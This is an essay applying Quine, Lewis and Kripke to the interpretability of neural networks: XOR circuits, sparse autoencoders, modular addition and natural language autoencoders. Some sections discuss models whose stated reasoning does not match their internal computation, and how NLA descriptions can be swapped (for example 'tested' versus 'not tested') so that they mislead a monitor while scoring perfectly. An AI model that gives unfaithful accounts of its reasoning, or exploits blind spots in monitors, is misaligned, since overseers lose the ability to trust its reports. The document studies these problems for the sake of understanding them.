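### Many explanations of a network that computes XOR

XOR is the logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A system can compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both are. Another method is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods give the right output for all four pairs of inputs, so an interpreter has to look inside a network to find out which it uses.

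In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the interpretations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then looked for every way to assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit allowed 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They did not count readings that merely swapped 0 and 1, so most of these readings differ in more than notation.

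Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. Suppose an algorithm has an intermediate step that checks whether both inputs are 1, and an interpreter proposes that two particular neurons perform it. She can run the network on one pair of inputs, swap in those neurons' activations from another pair, and see whether the output matches what the algorithm would give with the same swap. The researchers found 159 ways of mapping the algorithms onto neurons that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

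The median number of circuit readings rose with network size, from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training one network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

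Some of these explanations may be compatible. If two separate parts of a network can each compute XOR, an interpreter can report both without contradiction. A circuit that works in isolation might still do nothing useful in the complete network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and give a causal justification for leaving out any component.

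Even so, this is worse than ordinary underdetermination, because the researchers knew every weight and could run every test their criteria required. More evidence of the same kind would not have reduced the number of explanations, so they needed a better criterion. The results don't rule out such a criterion, and they come from very small networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

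### Circuits that change with the analyst's settings

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers use search programs with many adjustable settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the settings matter when searching GPT-2 small, an early language model, for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven settings, including how to disable a component and how to measure the effect, using only options from published work. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing which layers were most important and how widely the mechanism was spread.

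Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two combinations picked at random disagreed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent of the total) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28 per cent) mainly to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the rate of disagreement fell to 27 per cent. At a fixed size, the circuits also produced more consistent statements than random circuits did, so the search was finding something real about the model.

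These circuits are poor examples of interpretations that fit the evidence equally well, because such circuits should have got the same sentences right. Knowing that one circuit succeeded on a sentence barely helped predict whether another would. Further tests could therefore tell many of them apart, and some settings may be worse than others. A single circuit, found with a single set of defensible settings, is weak evidence about where in a model a behaviour comes from. Mahale tested only one model and one task, so it is unclear how far the figures would apply to current models.

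### Whether sparse autoencoders find the right units

An interpreter who uses a sparse autoencoder must choose how finely to divide what a model represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain such a set.

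Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The training penalty favours descriptions with few active features, so it encourages the larger dictionary to learn a single "blue square" feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

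Leask and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It broke many of them down into recognisable parts. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the features in smaller dictionaries trained directly on the model. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the original features, so the Einstein feature may contain information that its parts leave out.

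Researchers tested whether smaller dictionaries were complete by adding features from larger ones. If an added feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the model's activations, it had supplied missing information; if it made the reconstruction worse, it had duplicated something already there. Larger dictionaries contained both kinds of feature. For instance, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in a dictionary half the size.

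Davidson compared rival interpretations of a speaker to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison fits the blue square, because someone who reports "blue" and "square" disagrees with someone who reports "blue square" only if one of them adds that the network computes with those units. It doesn't fit "make sure", because the smaller dictionary leaves something out, whereas every Celsius temperature has a Fahrenheit equivalent. So some dictionaries can be better than others even though none is canonical.

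### More interventions

Interventions are the best way to reduce underdetermination. When researchers replaced the Texas features with the California ones and the model answered "Sacramento", they ruled out many readings that had fitted the original answer. Mahale's circuits succeeded on different sentences, so more testing should reduce their number too. More testing would not reduce the number of mappings for the XOR network, because the remaining ones had already passed all the interventions.

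Interventions can't resolve the inscrutability of reference. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Rome is", and researchers replace its Rome features with its Paris features, so that it outputs "French" instead of "Italian". On the usual interpretation, the model now represents Paris and describes it as French. On a shifted interpretation, the Paris features stand for Rome, and "French" stands for something that is true of Rome. Both interpretations predict the same word, however many features the researchers swap. An English explanation of the model would face the same problem if someone reinterpreted all the words in the explanation together.

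### Simpler explanations

An interpreter could prefer the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists routinely do. This is a sensible response to underdetermination, but in the XOR experiments it still left several candidates. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

Simplicity also depends on what the interpreter counts. The dictionary with six features is simpler if she counts entries, and the one with nine is simpler if she counts the features needed to describe a blue square.

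Which interpretation is simpler depends on the language in which the interpreter explains it, so simplicity alone doesn't resolve inscrutability. In English, "is Italian" is easier to explain than "is the city that an Italian city shifts to", but that may not hold in every language. Nelson Goodman made the point with the invented words "grue" and "bleen". Up to some time *t*, "grue" applies to green things and "bleen" to blue things, and after *t* they trade places. An English speaker needs to mention *t* to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention it to define "green", as whatever is grue up to *t* and bleen afterwards. To call one of these languages simpler, the interpreter needs a reason to start with green rather than grue.

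### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis held that when several interpretations fit everything else about a speaker, the correct one assigns the most natural referents, a view philosophers call reference magnetism. He thought some properties are more natural than others, whatever language anyone speaks. Green things, for example, resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. So "green" means green rather than grue, and "gavagai" refers to rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts. By the same reasoning, "plus" would mean addition rather than some contrived rule that has agreed with it in every case so far.

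In the 1970s, Lewis wrote that we should be suspicious of any method that is supposed to settle objectively whether "gavagai" is true of lasting rabbits or of time-slices of them. He changed his view in response to Putnam's argument, which seemed to allow any word to refer to anything.

Of the four remedies, the appeal to naturalness is the only one that directly answers the inscrutability of reference. In the example of the three cities, it counts against letting "Paris" refer to Rome because that interpretation keeps "Paris is French" true only by giving "is French" a contrived meaning. The problem lies in the predicate, since Rome itself is no less natural than Paris. However, this remedy requires accepting naturalness as a basic fact about the world, and an interpreter has no independent way of measuring it. Many philosophers will find that no easier to accept than Quine's conclusion.

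Lewis's preference for natural categories also needs careful handling with artificial systems. Wolves and snow are both natural categories, so the preference doesn't settle which of them the image classifier was tracking. It might even lead an interpreter to choose snow over light backgrounds before she had tested the classifier on sand. The preference is meant for breaking ties, and an interpreter who uses it too early may attribute human categories to a network that doesn't have them.

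### The interpreter's purpose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Someone who wants to stop a model from discussing Einstein may do well with a single Einstein feature, whereas someone studying how the model associates scientists with countries would want the features that make it up. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar view of circuits, that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network.

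Quine, who never denied that translation works, gave translators much the same advice. He thought a translator should choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation go smoothly, even though no fact makes it uniquely correct. A purpose therefore lets an interpreter act even if all three claims are true, but it doesn't refute any of them. In cases of ordinary underdetermination, she can also use her purpose to decide which differences are worth testing. A farmer who wants a camera to warn of wolves in July needs to find out whether it detects wolves or snow, but has no reason to care whether it detects wolves or undetached wolf parts.

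Purpose is less help in choosing an interpretation when people with the same purpose reach conflicting conclusions. If two auditors are explaining a model to a regulator, and one says a behaviour comes mainly from the early layers while the other says the late ones, they can't both be right. Mahale proposes that anyone filing such a claim should list the settings a competent analyst could defend and report how many of them support it. The most lenient threshold in the study required support from 80 per cent of settings, and the most common statement had support from 41 per cent.

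### What access to the weights settles

Quine's translator can observe only what people say and do, whereas someone interpreting a model may be able to read every weight and record every activation. This difference does not by itself show that Quine's problem came from being unable to look inside.

Noam Chomsky objected to Quine that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees, so translation should be no different. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Once scientists adopt a theory of nature, it fixes the facts about tables, but according to Quine translation remains open even given "the whole truth about nature", including whatever is inside the speaker's head. He denied only that the physical facts select one translation. He accepted that people have inner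 states which explain their behaviour, and he thought that these states make most ordinary statements about beliefs true or false.

Access to the weights is therefore not enough to refute Quine, although it removes much ordinary underdetermination. An interpreter with the weights of the wolf classifier can compute its response to any photograph, including ones that nobody has taken. Quine also tended to assume that only facts about observable behaviour are relevant to translation, and an interpreter who can see how a model produces its answers has good reason to reject that assumption.

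Knowing a model's weights does not resolve the inscrutability of reference. A complete list of its weights and activations is a list of numbers, and the usual and shifted interpretations of "Paris" fit it equally well. If something makes the word refer to Paris, it is the word's history or the naturalness of the usual interpretation, and neither is in the weights.

Facts about a model's internal workings could matter more for the indeterminacy of whole translations. A translation should preserve the links among sentences, and an interpreter with full access can trace many of these links inside the model. For example, she can see which states lead it from a claim about Dallas to one about Austin. Each link she finds adds a condition that rival translations have to meet. Quine conjectured, but did not prove, that two translations could meet all such conditions and still disagree about what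 a sentence says. Detailed knowledge of the model's internals could make his conjecture less plausible, even if it can't show that only one translation would survive.

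## Deciding which rule a model follows

If a model has correctly answered every sum people have typed in, its answers fit addition, but they also fit other rules that agree with addition on those sums and differ from it elsewhere. Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, when he asked what makes it true that someone who says "plus" means addition.

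### Plus and quus

Suppose Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ana's past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to use the word as she always has. Kripke agrees that this is crazy, but he thinks some fact about Ana must make it false. The sceptic even allows her a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour while she looks for that fact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains.

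She might say that she learned a general rule rather than a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has also used the word "count" only finitely many times. The sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant a procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more. Any further rule she states to explain "count" will contain words that raise the same question.

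A more promising answer is that Ana was disposed to say 125, meaning that she would have said it if asked. Kripke's sceptic has three objections. First, some numbers are too long for Ana to take in during her lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them. A version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers therefore fits all her dispositions. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, he answers 28 to 19 + 19, and a theory that determines what he means from his dispositions implies that he means a function other than addition and has computed it correctly. Third, a disposition concerns what Ana *would* answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what she *should* answer.

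In reply to the objection about long numbers, Simon Blackburn argued that a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, since it would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri. Perhaps Ana would likewise give the sum of numbers she will never see. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without changing, whereas Ana might need a brain the size of the universe. We can learn little about Ana as she is now from what she would do with such a brain.

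### A network with 12,769 possible questions

Before applying this argument to a network, an interpreter should ask whether she can test every input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained on 30 per cent of them and tested on the rest, where accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. A quus-like exception can't go unnoticed in a table this small, and the network can't receive a number above 112.

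Even a complete test shows only which symbols the network outputs in response to which others. Suppose every symbol stood for twice its usual number, modulo 113. Then "3 + 4 = 7" would mean that 6 + 8 = 14, which is also true, and every other correct line in the table would stay true as well. This is the same kind of shift that made "Paris" refer to Rome.

A language model has a longest possible input, so its possible inputs are finite too. But there are nearly 10⁷⁰ pairs of 35-digit numbers alone, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested models that had learned to add numbers up to a certain length. The models' accuracy was nearly perfect up to that length and collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues infer that the models had not learned the rule for addition, because the rule is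 the same for longer numbers, and memory limits should have caused a more gradual decline.

That is a reasonable conclusion about how the models work, but it doesn't answer the sceptic, who wants to know whether such a model is adding badly beyond a certain length or correctly computing something like quus. Barman and colleagues propose better tests, in which a model must state a general formula and apply it to new numbers, or apply one rule repeatedly. But these tests also produce a finite set of answers, so the sceptic could reinterpret a perfect score in the same way.

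### Different methods for the same answers

An interpreter who knows what answers a network gives can then ask which algorithm produces them. Nanda and colleagues' network used two in succession. Early in training, it had memorised the training pairs and did badly on the rest. It became accurate on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The method it ended up with resembles turning the hand of a clock. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly round a clock face. To add 100 and 50, move the hand 100 steps from zero and then 50 more, and it will pass zero and stop at 37. The network does this on five circles at once, going round each at a different rate $k$. To decide between possible answers $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$, it in effect adds up five terms of the form

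$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each term is highest at the right answer. On a single circle some wrong answers score almost as well, but they differ from circle to circle, so the right answer stands out much more clearly in the total. When the researchers removed the five rates from the network's computation, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of the rates improved it slightly. Small networks can have many circuits that fit the same tests, but these two results would be hard to explain if the network were still looking up memorised answers.

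Networks trained on the same task may use different methods. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could change the mechanism a network learned.

The result also depends on which pattern researchers look for. Networks that multiply modulo 113 had seemed to use nearly every rate, with no simple structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this appearance to an analysis designed for addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 when divided by 113, so one can multiply these numbers by adding exponents. For instance, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 243 and leaves a remainder of 17. Once the researchers described the numbers by their exponents, a simple structure appeared, much like the one for addition. The function the network computes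 is therefore multiplication, and its method is to add exponents.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, Lindsey and colleagues trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 through two parallel paths. One is approximate and ends in a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which deals only with last digits, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths favour 95.

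The model also uses the last-digit feature outside explicit sums. The feature was active when the model completed the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model answered 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model applies one procedure in many settings, which is part of what people expect of someone who has learned to add.

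The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the schoolbook method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation and the method differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, while training directly shaped how it adds.

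The reply is false as an account of what happened inside the model, but it is still a good justification of the answer, because anyone who follows those steps will see that 95 is right. People sometimes do the same when they recognise an answer at once and then give a textbook reason for it. So an interpreter has two reasons not to let a model's own statement settle which rule it follows. Kripke's question about "count" applies to the words in the statement, and the statement may not describe the process that produced the answer.

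The second difficulty remains even when the prompt supplies the rule. Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding digit by digit and told them to write out every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 sums right, but its written steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. It must often have reached the sum without following the steps it wrote. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 per cent right. Stronger models may do much better, but a correct sum would still be weak evidence that they had used the rule in the prompt.

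### What the weights settle

Someone with access to a network's weights may think she can answer the sceptic directly, because she can calculate the network's output for any input it accepts, including sums nobody has ever typed in. If the network gives 5 for 68 + 57, or starts making mistakes at 36 digits, she can find out in advance. This is an advantage over interpreting Ana, whose dispositions run out at a point nobody can locate.

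Smith's case is harder. Suppose a network's weights make it drop every carry, so that it outputs 85 for 36 + 59. Inspecting the weights shows why it outputs 85, but not that 85 is a mistake. If the network's rule is simply whatever its weights compute, then every output it could produce is correct, including 85.

*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) summarises a 1984 lecture in which Kripke made a similar point about machines. Suppose a device gives the right product for every pair of numbers below some enormous limit and zero after that. It could be a multiplier that fails at the limit, or a perfectly working example of what Burgess calls a "nultiplier". Kripke held that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to carry out, and that its physical properties don't determine which program that is.

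Weights can serve as the program in this sense, but only as a standard for the hardware. If a faulty chip made the carry-dropping network output 95, the chip would have malfunctioned relative to the weights, even though the answer was right. Edward Stabler's *Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies to Kripke that the usual definition of physical computation can determine which function a machine computes without circularity. If he is right, it may be a fact that this network computes addition without carrying, but whether it *should* carry would still be an open question.

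David Lewis's appeal to naturalness, which favours addition over quus, has the same limitation. Boghossian doubts that the naturalness of properties such as green extends to mathematical functions. Even if it does, it would only help us choose among rules that fit the network's answers, and addition doesn't fit the answer 85. The most natural rule that does fit is probably to add each column and ignore the carries, which makes 85 correct.

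### What could make 85 a mistake

The standard has to come from outside the weights, and the most plausible sources are the network's training, its designers' purpose and its users' practice.

| Source of the standard | Is 85 a mistake? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | No | No output could ever be a mistake |
| The training objective | Yes, if it rewarded correct sums | The examples cover only some cases |
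| The designers' purpose | Yes, if they wanted a network that adds | Designers may have had no view about a task |
| The users' practice | Yes, if they use it for ordinary sums | Users may want different things |

The training objective seems the most objective of these standards, because the developer has a record of it, but the training examples do not determine a single rule. Those for addition modulo 113 covered only 30 per cent of the table, and countless rules agree on those pairs and differ on the rest. It is still natural to look to training for the standard if states of a network get their functions from it, as functional theories hold. Barman and colleagues consider treating the objective as something more general, like a disposition that extends to new cases, but reply that this only brings back the question of whether it is a disposition to compute addition or quus. For a language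 model, the objective of predicting text can also give the wrong standard. In a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the best prediction after "two and two make" may well be "five".

The designers' purpose can settle the cases that the examples leave out, since the designers obviously wanted addition modulo 113 for every pair. Burgess suggests that people rarely notice that Kripke's problem applies to computers because they know someone designed them to carry out a particular algorithm. We would not know this about a computer that fell from the sky, and we do not know it about the human brain, unless a god designed it and has told us what it is for. In this respect a network is easier to interpret than a person. But the sceptic can still ask what makes it true that the designers mean addition, so their purpose settles which rule the network follows only if something settles which rule people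 follow.

Kripke himself, on Wittgenstein's behalf, stopped looking for such a fact within the individual. On this view, we can say that Ana means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes aren't too bizarre. Saying so is useful in practice because someone buying five apples wants a grocer who will go on counting as other people do. Critics object that this only moves the problem to the community, which has also done only finitely many sums.

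Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies the idea to language models and concludes that only people can make a model's outputs correct or incorrect. He thinks a model can produce the right sums without following the rule for addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice of correction and justification. He doesn't think greater ability would change this. An interpreter can accept that only people make outputs correct or incorrect without accepting that models don't follow rules. Shopkeepers' practice makes 85 the wrong total for a bill whether the network takes part in that practice or is merely their tool.

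In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) asks which users get to stipulate what a computer is computing, calls the question difficult, and leaves it open. Someone calculating times on a twelve-hour clock wants 9 + 5 to be 2, while a shopkeeper wants 14. Benchmarks don't settle such conflicts because, as Barman and colleagues point out, a benchmark is a fixed record of judgments about particular cases, whereas a community keeps correcting its speakers as new cases come up.

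For most sums these standards agree, and an interpreter can call 85 a mistake without further explanation. They disagree when a teacher trains the network on the worksheets of pupils who forget to carry, to predict their errors. The answer 85 is then correct by both the training objective and the teacher's purpose. If a shopkeeper later uses the same network to add up a bill, the customer can rightly complain that the total is wrong, even though the weights have not changed.

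## Translating internal states into English

An interpreter who labels a direction "cats" has to think of the label before she can test it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates a candidate for her by turning an activation into a few lines of English about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the method to several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One test reused the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". For the activation at the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line, the NLA output a description of a playful verse, probably about a greedy rabbit.

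Developers train an NLA to turn an activation into text and then turn the text back into the activation. A pair of models can get good at this round trip even if much of the text is false, so text that looks like a translation of the activation may not be an accurate one.

### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

An NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent that token, and the verbaliser generates a description in the usual way. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which was two-thirds of the way through the model in the main Claude experiments. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and a simple learned formula turns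 its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

If $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between an activation $h$ and the version rebuilt from its description:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(V(h))\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction score compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

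$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. In each training step, the verbaliser produces descriptions and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original. The step also adjusts the reconstructor to get closer next time.

None of this requires the descriptions to be readable English. An untrained verbaliser outputs nonsense because it has never received an activation from a deep layer in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by training both models on summaries of ordinary texts. They cut the texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one up to the cut, listing what a language model would need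 to be thinking about there to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The reconstruction score after this stage was about 0.3–0.4, and training on the round trip raised it to 0.6–0.8.

During that second stage, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbaliser's probabilities for each next token have moved from those it had after the warm start. Training favours a change of wording only if it helps the reconstructor enough to outweigh the penalty.

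The descriptions are in English because of the warm start and the penalty, so the source of the summaries matters. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from the text alone, without the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what another model might be doing with that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces biases, which they did not study carefully.

### From rabbit to mouse

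To find out whether the description of the couplet had anything to do with the rhyme, the researchers edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference $\Delta$ between the two to Claude's own activation at the line break, with a number $\alpha$ setting the strength:

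$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the researchers applied the edit strongly enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. When the researchers replaced the activation entirely with one rebuilt from the edited description, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved as before.

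The experiment shows that the description is connected to something that influences the rhyme. But a vector built from text full of the word "mouse" might push a model towards "mouse" regardless of what the original activation represented. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the difference between the vectors built from the two versions. Odd answers became much more common, even though neither "reward" nor "penalty" names a number.

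Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture what Claude believes about the situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way. The original behaviour also changed with small edits to the prompt and did not seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

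### Invented details

Many statements in NLA descriptions are false. The description of the couplet quotes earlier lines that were never in the prompt, and the description of a passage about Korean historical records names a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They found that claims about the general theme of a passage are true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

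Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source passage. It found that the passage contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims, depending on the NLA. In one example, the passage gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three different real names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames slightly resemble Grizzell, which may be enough to help a reconstructor.

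These figures might be somewhat too high, because a correct claim about what the model is about to do could count as unsupported by the passage. The descriptions are also informative, since a judge that read only the description picked the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates more than 96 per cent of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether training makes confabulation worse. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, but neither result suggests that longer training would remove the errors.

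### Activation oracles

Developers can also train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about an activation. As Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, they train it on questions whose answers they know, such as what instructions a hidden system prompt contains or which tokens came just before the activation. Training can then penalise a wrong answer directly, whereas NLA training penalises the verbaliser for a false claim in a description only if the claim makes the reconstruction worse.

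Developers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, but interpreters mostly want answers to other questions. The wording of a question can also mislead an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent. Asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one oracle produced an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question that could prompt such a story, and it can mention things nobody thought to ask about.

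Both methods use one language model to interpret another. Millicent Li and colleagues, whose work Denamganaï cites, found that the interpreting model's answers often reflected its own knowledge instead of that of the model under study. If an oracle answers "Austin", the activation might have encoded Austin, or it might have encoded only Texas, with the oracle supplying the rest.

### Swapping the words

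Suppose a model has just two activations, +1 when someone is testing it and −1 when nobody is. One NLA describes them correctly. Another swaps the two descriptions, and its reconstructor reverses the swap.

| | First NLA | Second NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Description of +1 | "tested" | "not tested" |
| Description of −1 | "not tested" | "tested" |
| Rebuilt from the description of +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rebuilt from the description of −1 | −1 | −1 |
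| Reconstruction score | 1 | 1 |

Read as English, every description from the second NLA is false, yet its score is perfect.

Denamganaï proves that this can happen to any NLA. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that replaces each possible description with another and never sends two descriptions to the same one. If the verbaliser applies $\sigma$ to everything it outputs, and the reconstructor undoes $\sigma$ before reading, the two changes cancel out:

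$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h))$$

Any score that depends only on the round trip therefore stays the same. A second proposition is that someone who reads the relabelled descriptions at face value does exactly as well as someone who reads the original ones but interprets the words according to $\sigma$, for example by taking "tested" to mean "not tested". How much a reader learns therefore depends on whether she interprets the words by the same convention as the NLA uses. The reconstruction score doesn't measure this, so even a very high score doesn't guarantee that she will learn the truth.

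This leaves open whether higher scores tend to go with better descriptions among the NLAs that people train. The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely, since the verbaliser begins by using English words much as Claude does. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, shows that the plausibility of an NLA's claims depends heavily on the warm start. They gave one NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions. Its reconstruction score was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a standard NLA, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard NLA.

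The score can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is clearly useful. The reconstructor, however, has to guess a single direction $u$, also of length 1, and if $e$ points right, its expected error is

$$\tfrac12\|e-u\|^2+\tfrac12\|-e-u\|^2=2$$

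whatever $u$ is. The expected error is also 2 without any description, so training gives the verbaliser no reason to rule out up and down.

Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between up and right, a description that rules out up now helps a great deal. In tests on three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the useful information and produced fewer unsupported claims. For Gemma, a family of open models from Google, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 78 to 61 per cent. That is still far too high to take the claims at face value.

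### How the swap differs from Quine's argument

The swapped NLA resembles the shifted interpretation of the three cities because in both, two changes cancel out. But the shift of the cities kept true sentences true, while swapping "tested" and "not tested" makes true descriptions false. In this respect the swap is closer to Quine's thesis about whole sentences.

Quine's rival translations are supposed to fit all possible evidence, but the two NLAs have only one matching score. An interpreter can easily tell them apart by testing the model and reading the description. Denamganaï's result therefore shows underdetermination by a weak test, not indeterminacy.

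It is less obvious whether the second NLA's descriptions are false or just in a different language. Denamganaï starts from David Lewis's signalling games, in which a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have come to use it for. On that view, "not tested" means *tested* in the language of this verbaliser and reconstructor, and the descriptions are true. On a causal theory of reference, they are false, except perhaps if developers deliberately trained in the swap, as with the product code-named "Madrid". Either way, someone who reads the descriptions as English will believe the opposite of the truth.

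### Picking the true account

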